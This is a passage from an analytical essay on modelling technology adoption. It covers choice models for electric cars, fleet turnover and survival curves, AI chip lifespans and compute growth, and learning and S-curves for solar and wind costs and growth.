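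Electric cars have since spread faster than in either set of runs. According to the IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026), sales exceeded 20 million in 2025, a quarter of all new cars, and China alone had 44 million electric cars on its roads by the end of that year. In the runs with persistent worries, no model had more than 19 million worldwide in 2030. The runs with fading worries averaged 69 million in 2030, a number the world appears to have passed about five years early. The IEA projects that the electric fleet will grow more than sixfold to as many as 510 million by 2035, which implies a 2025 fleet of 73 to 85 million, including vans, buses and trucks.

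Another version of the model, in which nobody had any worries from the start, averaged only 158 million vehicles in 2030. Five more years of sales at the 2025 rate would add 100 million to the fleet before subtracting scrapped vehicles, enough to pass that figure as well. So changing preferences cannot be the whole explanation. Prices have also changed, and in China 70% of the battery-electric cars sold in 2025 were cheaper than the average conventional car.

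### Measured or tuned

The disutility costs are based on American data. For other regions, McCollum and colleagues multiplied them by factors derived from average driving distances and the World Values Survey, an international poll of attitudes. To estimate how many people drive a little or a lot, they used parts of the United States as stand-ins for other countries, sometimes matching them by population density. This is a reasonable way to fill the gap, but nobody had measured buyers' concerns in places such as Jakarta.

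In other models, modellers choose the equivalent number so that the model matches the past. GCAM's modellers multiply each option in the logit formula by a share weight. *Economic Choice in GCAM*, documentation from JGCRI, the institute that maintains the model, explains that these weights capture the effects of local tastes, existing infrastructure and barriers to entry. A new technology has no past data to match, so the modellers start its weight low and raise it to a neutral value over the years. PNNL, the laboratory behind GCAM, describes a tool that adjusts the share weights and other settings until the model reaches a target the user has named, such as a level of electric-car uptake (PNNL, 2025). This helps researchers compare models on equal terms, but a model tuned to a target provides no evidence that the target is likely.

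The sensitivity is harder still to estimate, because past market shares are often consistent with more than one value. Suppose the new car in the worked example actually has 18% of the market. A sensitivity of 0.5 and a disutility cost of $5,000 reproduce that share, but so do a sensitivity of 1 and a disutility cost of $3,500. If the car's price then falls by another $2,000, the two versions give shares of 38% and 62%. JGCRI's *Nested logit architecture*, which covers land use in GCAM, says that choosing the sensitivities involved some expert judgement, and that the model reproduces history whatever values are chosen, so the choice affects only its projections.

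To measure sensitivity, analysts need a price that changes for reasons unrelated to demand. American tax credits of up to $7,500 for electric cars ended after September 2025, and the cars' share of sales fell to 6–7% in the last quarter, compared with about 10% for the full year. If every buyer had lost the full credit, the sensitivity would be below 0.1 per $1,000, far less than the 0.5 in the worked example. The true figure could be higher, because some buyers had never qualified and sellers may have cut their prices, or lower, because some people had rushed to buy before the deadline.

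Even a well-measured preference can go out of date. In Türkiye, electric cars went from just over 1% of sales in 2022 to more than 20% in 2025, helped by low taxes and a domestic manufacturer. A disutility cost estimated there in 2022 would have been of little use three years later.

*Assessing the behavioral realism of energy system models* (Ball-Burack, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a review from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, compares the models with research on why households adopt solar panels, electric cars and heat pumps. The models concentrate on economic factors, which the research generally finds matter most. The gaps are in factors of moderate importance. Models of a single sector, or agent-based models that simulate many separate households, can represent these more realistically. Galster and Faaij (2025) are more critical and think energy system models take too little account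 of how households behave. Given the record on electric cars, I would side with the Berkeley review on priorities and think a modeller should get prices right before adding a long list of buyers' worries.

### How fast firms and workers take up AI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will be adopted slowly. They separate progress in AI methods from the products built with them, and both from the spread of those products through the economy. Even if the methods improve quickly, they argue, the products can spread no faster than people, organisations and laws can change, and they spread most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They compare AI with electricity. Factories needed about forty years to gain much from it, because their owners had to reorganise both buildings and work around many small motors instead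 of one steam engine.

Surveys of individuals show much faster uptake. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, in *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, found that about 55% of American adults under 65 used generative AI in August 2025, up from 45% a year earlier. Three years after their first mass-market products, the personal computer had reached about 20% and the internet about 30%. But a computer was a large purchase, while anyone with a phone can try a chatbot for free.

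Responding to earlier figures from the same researchers, Narayanan and Kapoor noted that most people used the tools so rarely that AI accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. By August 2025 those researchers put the share at 5.7%, up from 4.1% nine months before. The share is still small, but it is growing faster than the comparison with electricity would suggest.

AI use has been slower to affect pay. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in occupations exposed to AI and linked their answers to official records. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time, and the study ruled out average effects on earnings or hours of more than 1%. The data end in 2024, before AI agents were common, so they support the slow-adoption argument for chatbots but are weak evidence about agents.

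Estimates of how many firms use AI depend heavily on the survey question. Late in 2025 the US Census Bureau stopped asking firms whether they used AI to produce goods or services and began asking whether they used it in any business function. The share answering yes rose from about 10% to about 17%. A modeller who fitted a growth curve through both figures would mistake the change in wording for a jump in adoption.

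Some of the parameters in a choice model of AI adoption can be estimated. Price response is the easiest, because AI companies record every request. In its Economic Index report of September 2025, Anthropic compared the tasks that business customers sent to its models and found that tasks costing 1% more were used about 0.3% less. Because this compares different tasks, it mixes the effect of price with differences in usefulness. A company could measure the price response properly by varying its prices at random.

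Sudden rules also let researchers measure how people respond. When Italy's privacy regulator caused ChatGPT to go offline there in 2023, David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half for two working days, then recovered as people found ways round the block. A model that treated the ban as a prohibitive cost would not have predicted the recovery.

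Stated trust is harder to convert into a disutility cost, because people may use AI systems without trusting them. In a 2025 survey of 47 countries by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, 46% of people were willing to trust AI systems, yet 66% used them regularly. Encouragement from an employer looks like a better predictor of use, since 83% of the Danish workers whose employers encouraged chatbots had used them, against 47% of the others.

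Reorganisation costs matter most to the argument about speed, and they are the least well measured. Suppose a firm must spend $10,000 per worker to rearrange its work around AI and then saves $4,000 a year for five years. The savings are worth about $17,300 at a discount rate of 5% but only $9,700 at 30%, so a firm as impatient as the buyers of air conditioners would not invest. If managers expect a better system to make the new arrangement obsolete in two years, the investment isn't worthwhile even at 5%. But an agent that can use the same software and email as an employee may need much less reorganisation than an electric motor did. Narayanan and Kapoor's timetable depends on reorganisation costs staying high, and surveys of chatbot users can't show whether they will.

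### When the choosers watch one another

A logit model works for a large group of people who choose mostly independently of one another, but the few companies that build the most advanced AI, and the governments that regulate them, base their choices partly on what they expect their rivals to do.

Imagine two developers who must each decide whether to release a risky model early or wait. If the rival releases early, releasing early is worth $2 billion more than waiting, because the rival would otherwise take the customers. If the rival waits, it is worth $2 billion less, because of the danger of an accident. Let *p* be the probability that each developer releases early. The average advantage of an early release is then 4*p* − 2 billion dollars. With a sensitivity of 2 per $1 billion, a logit model requires

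*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−2 × (4*p* − 2)))

Three values satisfy this equation: about 2%, 50% and about 98%. The middle one is unstable, since a slight change in either company's expectations pushes both towards one of the others. The same payoffs and sensitivity can therefore lead to two opposite outcomes, depending on what each company believes about the other. A public commitment or an outside inspection might change that belief, but analysts can't infer it from past market shares. They would do better to write the two outcomes as separate scenarios and, within each, use the logit model for the millions of customers who decide afterwards.

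## Replacing old vehicles, power plants and chips

Choice models estimate what people buy in a given year, but most cars on the road that year were bought earlier. To get from sales to the whole fleet, modellers separate stocks from flows. A stock is the amount of something that exists at one moment, such as the cars in use on 31 December. A flow is the amount that enters or leaves the stock over a period, such as a year's sales or a year's scrapping. The stock at the end of a year equals the stock at the start, plus sales, minus scrapped cars.

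### The cohort equation

A cohort model keeps this account separately for each year's sales. The number of cars of age *a* in use in year *t* is

*N*(*t*, *a*) = *S*(*a*) × *R*(*t* − *a*)

Here *R*(*t* − *a*) is the number of new cars registered *a* years earlier, and *S*(*a*) is the survival curve, the share of a year's cars still in use at age *a*. If buyers registered a million cars in 2016 and 84% of cars reach the age of ten, 840,000 are still on the road in 2026. Adding up the surviving cars of every age gives the fleet, and the same sum with electric registrations alone gives the number of electric cars.

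A country that buys a million cars a year and scraps each one after 16 years has a steady fleet of 16 million. If every buyer switches to electric cars one January, 5 million of the 16 million cars, or 31%, will be electric five years later. The share reaches 63% after ten years, and the country scraps its last petrol car in year 16.

Real cars do not all go at the same age. Modellers usually describe the spread with a Weibull curve, a formula that engineers also use for the failure of machine parts:

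*S*(*a*) = exp(−(*a* / *L*)^*k*)

With *k* = 3 and *L* = 17.9, the average life is still 16 years, but 84% of cars reach age ten, about half reach 16 and 7% reach 25. The first ten years hardly change, because owners scrap few young cars, but the last petrol cars take much longer to disappear.

| Years after the switch | Electric share if every car lasts exactly 16 years | Electric share with a Weibull curve |
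|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31% | 31% |
| 10 | 63% | 60% |
| 16 | 100% | 85% |
| 20 | 100% | 94% |

A gradual switch takes even longer. Ritchie's *How fast could your country's cars go electric?* includes a public cohort model that by default raises the electric share of sales by five percentage points a year. If the country above started from zero and followed that path, half of its new cars but only 17% of its fleet would be electric in the tenth year.

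### Europe's fleets, country by country

*Quantifying the impact of fleet turnover on electric vehicle uptake in Europe* (Möring-Martínez, Senzeybek and colleagues, 2025), a German Aerospace Center study, applies the equation to the 27 EU countries and Norway. It calculates a separate survival curve for each country by dividing the number of cars of each age in use in 2021 by the number registered when cars of that age were new. The electric car sales come from a choice model, run for seven groups of similar countries, in which all new cars have zero tailpipe emissions from 2035.

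Battery-electric cars made up 2% of the fleet at the start of the projection. Their share reaches 16% in 2030, 57% in 2040 and 85% in 2050, 15 years after the last sale of a new combustion car. The 2050 share would be 92% if scrapping returned to the faster rates of 2008, which would make the fleet about 20% younger, and 78% if the fleet became 20% older.

National differences are much larger. The average car was 6.2 years old in Luxembourg in 2021 and 19.5 in Bulgaria. In the study, Luxembourg and the Netherlands have the same electric share of sales, yet by 2030 electric cars make up 78% of the fleet in Luxembourg and 44% in the Netherlands. If all of Europe had Bulgaria's survival curve, electric cars would make up 20% of the European fleet in 2040 instead of 57%.

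Möring-Martínez and colleagues conclude that turnover now influences the electric share of the fleet more than sales do. Swapping in the fastest and slowest survival curves moves Austria's electric share in 2040 between 22% and 92%, while swapping in Norway's and Poland's sales moves it only between 56% and 89%. Much of this follows from the 2035 rule, which requires every country to reach the same sales share by the same date, so sales can differ only in how early they rise. If governments weakened the rule, sales would regain much of their influence.

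### Speeding up replacement in the United States

Slow turnover also prolongs the effect of a temporary policy. *Vehicle fleet turnover and the future of fuel economy* (Keith, Houston and Naumov, 2019) models a proposal to freeze American fuel-economy standards from 2020 to 2026. It finds that the freeze would raise the fleet's fuel use beyond 2040, because the less efficient cars from those six years would stay on the road. Physics World's *Long vehicle-lifetimes would exacerbate rollback of CAFE fuel-efficiency standards* (2019) puts the extra emissions at 2.5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2050, even though the modellers assumed that standards would catch up fully by then. In the same model, if every new car were electric from tomorrow, 10% of the cars on American roads would still burn fuel 20 years later. This is somewhat more than the 6% in the worked example, as expected when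 many vehicles last 30 years.

Paying owners to scrap old cars is the obvious way to speed up replacement. *Accelerating vehicle fleet turnover to achieve sustainable mobility goals* (Naumov, Keith and Sterman, 2022) reviews the American scheme of 2009, which paid people $3,500 to $4,500 to trade in an inefficient vehicle for a more efficient new one. In eight weeks it replaced 680,000 vehicles, less than 0.3% of a fleet of some 250 million, at a cost of $3 billion. By one estimate, only 370,000 of those sales would not have happened without the scheme, so the government spent about $8,100 on each additional sale.

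Naumov and colleagues then simulated longer schemes with a cohort model that tracks petrol and electric cars and light trucks in the US by year of age. Schemes that let people buy an efficient petrol car cut emissions only a little, at a high cost. Schemes that required an electric replacement did much better, because the extra sales also made electric cars cheaper, better known and easier to charge, so other people bought them too. The estimate of these further purchases depends on assumptions about learning and buyers' attitudes, which are far less certain than the calculation of how the fleet ages and is replaced.

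### Why the arithmetic is reliable, and what breaks it

Fleet accounting is among the most reliable parts of transport modelling. Owners have to register their cars, so modellers start from a count instead of an estimate. The equation is an accounting identity that holds in any economy, so only the survival curve can go out of date, and it changes slowly. In nine EU countries, the average lifespan rose from 15 years in 2008 to 18.9 in 2021, an increase of less than 2% a year.

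Old cars also reduce the effect of sales forecast errors at first. If a modeller overestimates the electric share of sales by 20 percentage points every year, after five years the projected electric share of the steady fleet of 16 million will be only about 6 points too high. After 16 years, it will be the full 20 points too high.

Möring-Martínez and colleagues checked their curves by combining them with actual sales from 2014 to 2023. The result typically differed from the real electric share of the combined fleet by 0.11 percentage points. This was a weak test, because the real share was only about 2% at the end of the period and most of the electric cars were too new to have been scrapped, so almost any sensible curve would have passed. The sales model was a bigger problem, because it grouped Sweden with Norway and so gave Sweden too many electric cars.

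The used-car trade is a more serious problem. Western Europeans sell many of their older cars to the east, and a national survival curve counts exported cars as gone and imported cars as survivors. In countries that import many used cars, the curve therefore has a hump among middle-aged cars, which a Weibull curve cannot fit because it can only fall. Möring-Martínez and colleagues added a bell-shaped term for the imports, which raised the average fit across countries from 0.68 to 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

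The fix gets the number of cars right but may get their type wrong. The equation multiplies each country's own new-car sales by its survival curve, so it gives imported used cars the same electric share as the importing country's new cars from the same year. In the study's projections, electric cars make up about 30% of sales in Eastern Europe in 2030 and 70% in Central Europe. If a Pole buys a six-year-old German car in 2036, the model gives it a 30% chance of being electric, though the German share for 2030 would be a better guess. Trade also prevents every country from having Luxembourg's survival curve, because other countries have to take the used cars that a country with a very young fleet sells.

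Longer lives and early scrapping cause a different problem, because they make the survival curve depend on the policy under study. If a fuel standard makes new cars more expensive, some owners will keep their old cars for another year. American regulators first tried to include this effect when they proposed weakening the standards. Economists writing in Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, welcomed the attempt but argued that the agencies had left out other necessary steps and so overstated the benefits of weaker standards. The German study uses the same curve for every type of car. If many drivers still dislike electric cars after 2035, they may keep their petrol cars longer than any past generation did, which would make the curve least accurate in the years when it matters most.

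### When owners retire equipment that still works

Power plants follow the same equation. If coal plants run for 40 years and the total stays constant, owners replace a quarter of them in ten years. But a grid has far fewer plants than a country has cars, so individual decisions visibly change the curve. An owner who has already paid for a plant compares its running cost with the full cost of a new one, which is why the coal plant in the earlier example stayed open after the carbon tax.

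For AI chips the same comparison can favour early retirement, because each new generation does more computing per watt. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) describes how this affects a data centre that has run out of power. Suppose a kilowatt of old chips earns $10,000 a year, and a kilowatt of new chips earns $30,000 and costs $10,000 a year to buy. If the data centre has spare power, the owner keeps the old chips and adds new ones. If it has none, the old chips are using power that new chips could use, and replacing them raises the yearly profit from $10,000 to $20,000 per kilowatt. Identical chips can therefore be retired in a data centre that is short of power and kept in one that is not.

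### How long a chip lasts

Unlike vehicles, chips are not registered, and people in the industry use the word "life" to mean several things. In company accounts, it is the number of years over which a firm spreads a chip's cost. Large cloud companies use roughly five or six years, compared with 40 to 45 for steel mills and rail tracks, according to Fortune (2026). The choice involves considerable judgement. In 2025, Amazon shortened the period for some of its servers while Meta lengthened its own, according to the National Law Review.

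AI chips can probably keep working for longer than the accounts assume. A Meta study found that 9% of its AI processors failed in a year, according to an AFP report on SpaceDaily. At that rate, 62% would be left after five years if every failed chip were scrapped. But the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, according to Sean Goedecke, a software engineer who reviewed the evidence. Google still runs AI chips that are seven or eight years old at full use, according to Fortune (2025). Both companies gain if investors believe that chips last a long time, and a server can stay in service after technicians have replaced some of its parts.

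The economic life of chips is the most disputed. An AFP report cites the investor Michael Burry, who puts it at two to three years, and the analyst Gil Luria, who estimates that chips lose 85–90% of their market value within three to four years. But a fall in price is weak evidence of when chips are scrapped, since cars also lose most of their value long before they are scrapped. In GATE, 30% of chips are lost each year, which would leave about half of a year's purchases after two years. That is closer to the fall in prices than to anything operators report about retirement.

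Epoch AI measured the time from a chip design's release to its last known use in training one of the ten largest models at the time. For the five designs since Nvidia's V100, the median was 3.9 years and the range was 2.3 to 4.5. Because this period starts at the design's release, a company that buys the chip two years later gets only about two years of such use from it. After that, the chip can still run finished models for customers.

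A cohort model of AI therefore needs a survival curve for each use. The curve should follow physical and economic retirement when the question is how much computing the world can do, and the shorter frontier life when the question is who can train the most advanced models.

### A stock that is mostly new

Disagreement about chip lives matters less than one might expect, because the stock is growing so fast. If a stock grows by a factor *g* in a year, and owners scrap nothing, the share of it that is under a year old is

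1 − 1 / *g*

With *g* = 2.5, a stock of 100 units grows to 250 in a year, and the 150 new units are 60% of the total. After two years at that rate, 84% of the stock is less than two years old. Scrapping raises these figures. If owners scrapped 30% of the old chips, as in GATE, and the stock still grew 2.5-fold, 72% of it would be less than a year old, compared with 6% of the steady car fleet.

The real numbers are close to this. Analysts usually count AI computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same total peak speed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and that the stock had tripled during the year, so two-thirds of it was under a year old. A November 2026 finding in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the latest yearly growth of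 capacity at 2.6-fold, which makes 62% of it less than a year old. Capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold. If the old chips had kept the same performance on that work, 78% of that capacity would come from chips sold in the past year.

These rates differ from the 2.5-fold annual growth that Epoch AI published in October, which describes the chips added each quarter, not the total. If additions keep growing at a steady rate, the total eventually grows at the same rate. But additions grew about sixfold in 2023, so analysts should not treat 2.5 as a constant.

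Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips. It explains in the notes to *AI Chip Sales* that the last two years of shipments would make up most of the stock even if chips lasted forever. The delay before installation has a larger effect. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six. A three-month delay therefore reduces the working stock by 20%, while scrapping 9% of the chips that were already in use a year earlier would reduce it by only about 3%. An analyst with limited time to improve an estimate of working compute should therefore focus on installation times.

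Epoch AI already uses a form of cohort model to work out which chips OpenAI has. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* assigns each year's added capacity to the mix of chips that Nvidia sold that year, and assumes OpenAI keeps them for several years because it mostly rents on long contracts. This gives about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, up from 400,000 a year earlier, so three-quarters of OpenAI's computing power was less than a year old.

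### Sorting the stocks that AI depends on

An AI scenario involves several stocks that turn over at very different speeds, and a single "speed of adoption" hides this.

| Stock | How long a unit lasts | What sets the pace of change |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed models | Days to months on a developer's own servers, indefinitely as a downloaded copy | The developer's release schedule |
| Chips | About three to eight years | New purchases, while growth is fast |
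| Robots | Roughly a decade for industrial robots | Factory capacity at first, scrapping later |
| Data centres and power supply | Decades | Construction and grid connections |
| Firms' software and procedures | Little data, sometimes decades | Reorganisation and staff time |

When a developer hosts a model itself, it can switch every customer to a new version within days, so a cohort model adds nothing. But downloaded copies never wear out, nobody counts them, and the developer cannot recall them. If a downloaded model turns out to be dangerous, newer models may reduce its share of use but will not remove it.

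General-purpose robots are so few that the early question is how fast factories can build them. A stock of 100,000 growing 2.5-fold a year would take about seven and a half years to reach 100 million. Turnover would matter only after that, when owners had to decide whether to scrap or keep older robots. The software that controls a robot is a separate stock that turns over much faster.

Data centres and power plants last so long that growth in their capacity depends almost entirely on new construction. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power capacity at a single data centre site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

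Company software and procedures may be the slowest to replace. Some banks still rely on programs that are several decades old. No register of procedures exists for estimating a survival curve, and past lifetimes could mislead because AI that writes software may make old programs cheaper to replace. A scenario writer would do better to ask a sample of firms when they last rebuilt a process than to use the survival curve for cars.

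### Where turnover limits compute

Where power is fixed, the growth of compute depends on how quickly old chips are replaced. If a data centre already uses all of its 100 megawatts, its owner can install new chips only by removing old ones. If the new chips do twice as much computing per watt, replacing a quarter of the old ones in a year raises the site's output by 25%, and replacing all of them only doubles it. In a country whose grid cannot supply more power, the growth of compute therefore depends on how quickly firms discard working chips, which makes the disagreement over whether a chip lasts three years or six important.

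A slowdown in spending would have a similar effect. Suppose the stock has grown 2.5-fold a year to 100 units, 60 of them added in the past year, and companies then keep adding 60 a year. If every chip lasts five years, the stock levels off at 300 after four years, and from then on all new purchases replace old chips. Better chips would delay this, because the same money buys more computing each year. Epoch AI thinks the leading developers' compute growth could slow within a few years, since yearly spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion. Scenarios that run past 2030 should therefore include a survival curve for chips, even though it makes little difference today.

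The age of the stock also matters for regulation. Suppose a government required every new AI chip to report its location, so that inspectors could find smuggled ones. If the world's computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, 60% of it would have the feature after one year and 84% after two. A similar rule for cars would cover 6% and 13% of cars over the same periods. But the chip rule would not apply to chips already sold. Those sold by the end of 2025 total 20 million H100-equivalents, nearly 12 times OpenAI's whole fleet at that date.

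## Falling costs and the speed of growth

The calculations for chips assumed growth of 2.5-fold a year. Energy modellers have spent decades trying to work out such rates for solar panels, wind turbines and batteries, which get cheaper as manufacturers make more of them and sell faster as they get cheaper. The modellers mostly use learning curves for costs and S-curves for sales.

### Learning curves

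In 1936 the American engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by a steady percentage each time the total number built doubled. Modellers now apply his rule to the unit cost of many products:

*C* = *C*₀ × (*Q* / *Q*₀)^(−*b*)

Here *C*₀ is the unit cost at cumulative production *Q*₀, *C* is the unit cost at cumulative production *Q*, and *b* sets how fast costs fall. The learning rate is 1 − 2^(−*b*), so a *b* of 0.32 means costs fall by 20% each time cumulative production doubles. In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey puts the historical learning rate for solar panels at 20–25%.

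Small differences in the learning rate compound with every doubling of cumulative production. After ten doublings, when companies have made about a thousand times as many units, a product that started at $100 costs $20 at a learning rate of 15% and $6 at 25%. An error of ten percentage points in the learning rate here changes the projected cost more than threefold.

An alternative to the learning curve is a generalised form of Moore's law, in which costs fall by a fixed percentage each year regardless of production. The two are hard to tell apart. If cumulative production grows by 40% a year, it doubles about every two years, so a 20% learning rate lowers costs by about 10% a year. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares forecasts made with each rule and finds their errors highly correlated, even though the learning-curve forecasts had the advantage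 of using actual later production figures.

The same study's milk figures show how a learning rate can mislead. Over 78 years, the cost of milk fell by about 2% a year, while cumulative production rose by less than 1% a year. A learning curve fitted to those figures implies that costs fall by more than 80% with each doubling of cumulative production, but that rate probably reflects everything else that improved over the period.

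The choice of rule matters for policy because a subsidy that brings sales forward makes panels cheaper sooner only if production drives costs down. If costs simply fall with time, buyers could wait and pay less. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) cites a study of the Second World War which found that higher demand lowered prices, but that an exponential trend predicted prices about as well.

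### Forecasting costs from past records

Most learning-curve projections are a single line. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wide the band around a cost forecast should be. In its simplest form, for costs that fall at a steady average rate with random ups and downs, the typical error after *τ* years is

*K* × √(*τ* + *τ*² / *m*)

where *K* is the size of a typical year's deviation and *m* is the number of past years in the data. The first term inside the root is the random variation still to come. The second comes from misjudging the trend, a mistake that counts again every year. Twenty years ahead, the typical error is 5.5*K* with 40 years of data and 10*K* with five.

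Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, applied a learning-curve version of this method to solar, wind, batteries and electrolysers, which make hydrogen from water. Earlier work had tested the method by forecasting up to 20 years ahead from past dates, using only the data available at the time. Across about 6,000 such forecasts for 50 technologies, the errors were about as large as the formula predicted. But the tests used actual production figures for the forecast years, so they show only that the method can forecast costs for a given level of production.

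IAMs also use learning curves, but their 2,905 projections for 2010 to 2020 had solar investment costs falling by 2.6% a year on average, when they actually fell by 15% a year. Way and colleagues attributed much of this error to two restrictions: a floor cost, below which the modeller does not let the cost fall, and a limit on how fast a technology can spread. Solar costs had already fallen below several of these floors. Way and colleagues used no floors, and chose by hand how much of each technology the world would build in three scenarios.

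In the Fast Transition scenario, the world stops using fossil fuels by about 2050. In the Slow Transition it takes until about 2070, and in the No Transition scenario fossil fuels remain dominant. All three provide the same energy services. By 2050, the Fast Transition is expected to cost $514 billion a year less than No Transition. Up to 2070 it saves about $12 trillion at a discount rate of 1.4% and about $5 trillion at 5%, and it has a roughly 80% chance of being cheaper at any discount rate. The uncertainty about individual technologies is still large, with a 95% range of about $2 to $40 per MWh for solar power in 2050.

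The result depends on choosing technologies whose costs will keep falling. Way and colleagues acknowledge that most technologies do not get cheaper after inflation. The cost of capturing carbon has not fallen in 50 years of commercial use, and nuclear power has become more expensive. The past fall in solar and battery costs is a reason to choose them, but it does not guarantee that their costs will keep falling over the next ten doublings of cumulative production.

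Way and colleagues also wrote that they knew of no empirical evidence for floor costs. Four years later Farmer, one of those colleagues, and Baumgärtner found some for wind by splitting the cost of each technology into its parts. The cost of solar panels and the other costs of solar power, such as installation and permits, both fell by about 12% a year. Wind turbines got cheaper by about 4% a year, but the rest of a wind farm's cost has not fallen, perhaps because bigger turbines are harder to install. Baumgärtner and Farmer expect solar power to cost about $8 per MWh in 2050, or $12–15 if growth in production slows. They expect wind power to cost $43 by then, and its cost to keep falling towards a floor of about $35.

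A single rate of decline for a whole product's cost hides the slowdown that occurs when only some of its parts get cheaper. Suppose half of a $100 cost falls by 10% a year and the other half stays the same. The total falls by 5% in the first year, and an analyst who extended that rate would project a cost of $36 after 20 years. The actual cost would be $56, and by then it would be falling by only about 1% a year.

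### Why early data cannot show the ceiling

Successful technologies tend to follow an S-curve, with exponential growth at first and then a gradual levelling off. The usual formula is the logistic curve:

*y*(*t*) = *L* / (1 + exp(−*k* × (*t* − *t*₀)))

*L* is the ceiling, *k* is the early growth rate and *t*₀ is the midpoint, when growth is fastest. The table compares two technologies that each have 1% of the market today and a *k* of 0.3, but one will level off at 20% and the other at 80%.

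| Years from now | Market share with a ceiling of 20% | Market share with a ceiling of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.23% | 0.23% |
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 3.8% | 4.3% |
| 10 | 10% | 16% |
| 15 | 17% | 43% |

Past data could not have distinguished the two, and even in five years the gap will be half a point, which one unusual year could hide. The software always returns a number for *L*, even when an analyst fits the formula to early data.

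In *Probabilistic projections of global wind and solar power growth*, Jakhmola, Jewell and colleagues (2026) found this problem in real records. Their estimates of the ceiling often changed a lot as new years of data were added, but those of the peak growth rate, which equals *k* × *L* / 4, were much steadier.

### Growth caps

Since modellers cannot estimate the ceiling from the data, many set limits by hand. The US government's main energy model, the National Energy Modeling System (NEMS), raised the cost of wind power or restricted its growth to represent three problems: the best sites run out, factories cannot expand overnight, and a grid becomes harder to keep stable when much of its power depends on the weather. Koomey and his colleagues tested these limits in *A sensitivity analysis of the treatment of wind energy* (2001).

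In the central case the limits hardly mattered, because wind was too expensive to grow anyway. In their study, Osborn, Wood and colleagues then added carbon permits at $100 a ton, which made wind attractive. The unaltered model projected 15 gigawatts (GW) of American wind capacity in 2020. With all the limits removed, it projected 168 GW, and letting regions trade electricity as well raised this to 214 GW. So the limits had the most effect in the kind of scenario that analysts use to study climate policy.

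US wind capacity actually reached 118 GW after the record building year of 2020, according to EIA's *The United States installed more wind turbine capacity in 2020*. That is nearly eight times the capped projection, although the country never introduced a national carbon price. The comparison is rough because wind farms did receive a tax credit, and Osborn and colleagues had warned that their highest figures were not reasonable projections. Koomey later called such constraints arbitrary and thought they reflected modellers' limited understanding of power systems. But the bottlenecks are real, and a modeller can at least check a cap by applying it to the past and counting how often actual growth exceeded it.

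### PROLONG and growth in pulses

Jakhmola and colleagues avoid both a hand-set cap and a guessed ceiling in their model, PROLONG. They noticed that once wind or solar takes off in a country, growth speeds up and then often settles into a long period of roughly steady additions, interrupted by pulses of faster growth that are often set off by a change in policy. A curve fitted before growth levels off tends to project too much, and one fitted just after the first slowdown tends to project too little, because it misses the next pulse.

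The modellers first identify the year each technology took off in each country and discard the earlier data, since growth before takeoff is erratic. They then simulate 13,000 worlds, each with 150 countries of realistic sizes whose growth starts at different times and follows either one S-curve or two in succession. They cut off each world's records partway and train a machine-learning program to predict worldwide growth from the early national figures. Finally, they give the program the real national data.

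In Jakhmola and colleagues' median projection, onshore wind supplies 13.4% of the world's electricity in 2030 and solar 12.3%. By 2050 the medians are 26% and 21%, with half of the simulated outcomes between 21% and 34% for wind and between 15% and 29% for solar. At the COP28 climate summit in 2023, more than 130 countries pledged to triple renewable capacity by 2030. Jakhmola and colleagues estimate that this would require 16% from wind and 19% from solar. The 95th percentiles of their 2030 projections are 16.7% and 18.1%, so the pledge has roughly a one-in-twenty chance if past growth patterns hold. To meet it, the major economies would have to build wind 1.4 to 3 times as fast as they have recently, and solar 2 to 5 times as fast.

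When the team gave the model data only up to 2015, it projected shares of 7.8% for wind and 4.8% for solar in 2023. The real shares were 7% and 5.3%. An exponential curve fitted to the same global data gave 13% and 12%, and a simple S-curve gave 5% and 1.5%. PROLONG also beat the simpler methods on nuclear power, gas turbines and mobile phones. These results slightly overstate the model's accuracy, because the team chose the variant for each technology that had done best in such tests. PROLONG also cannot anticipate a sudden disruption such as a geopolitical crisis.

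Way and colleagues' Fast Transition runs almost entirely on solar and wind power by mid-century, while PROLONG's two medians for 2050 add up to less than half of electricity alone. Solar power may well become as cheap as Way and colleagues expect if the world builds that much of it, but land disputes, slow grid connections and local opposition can delay even the cheapest technology.

### Compute, cost per task and time horizons

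Compute has the firmest basis of the AI trends because, as Sarma and colleagues argue, it follows from the economics of hardware and from investors who risk their own money. But Epoch AI's figures for the chips sold each quarter cover less than four years and already include one large slowdown, after 2023.

The spending required could slow this trend further. Suppose better chips increase the computing available per dollar 1.4-fold each year. Spending would then have to grow 1.8-fold a year to keep compute growing 2.5-fold a year. If it started at $1 trillion, it would reach nearly $6 trillion in three years, close to 5% of today's world output.

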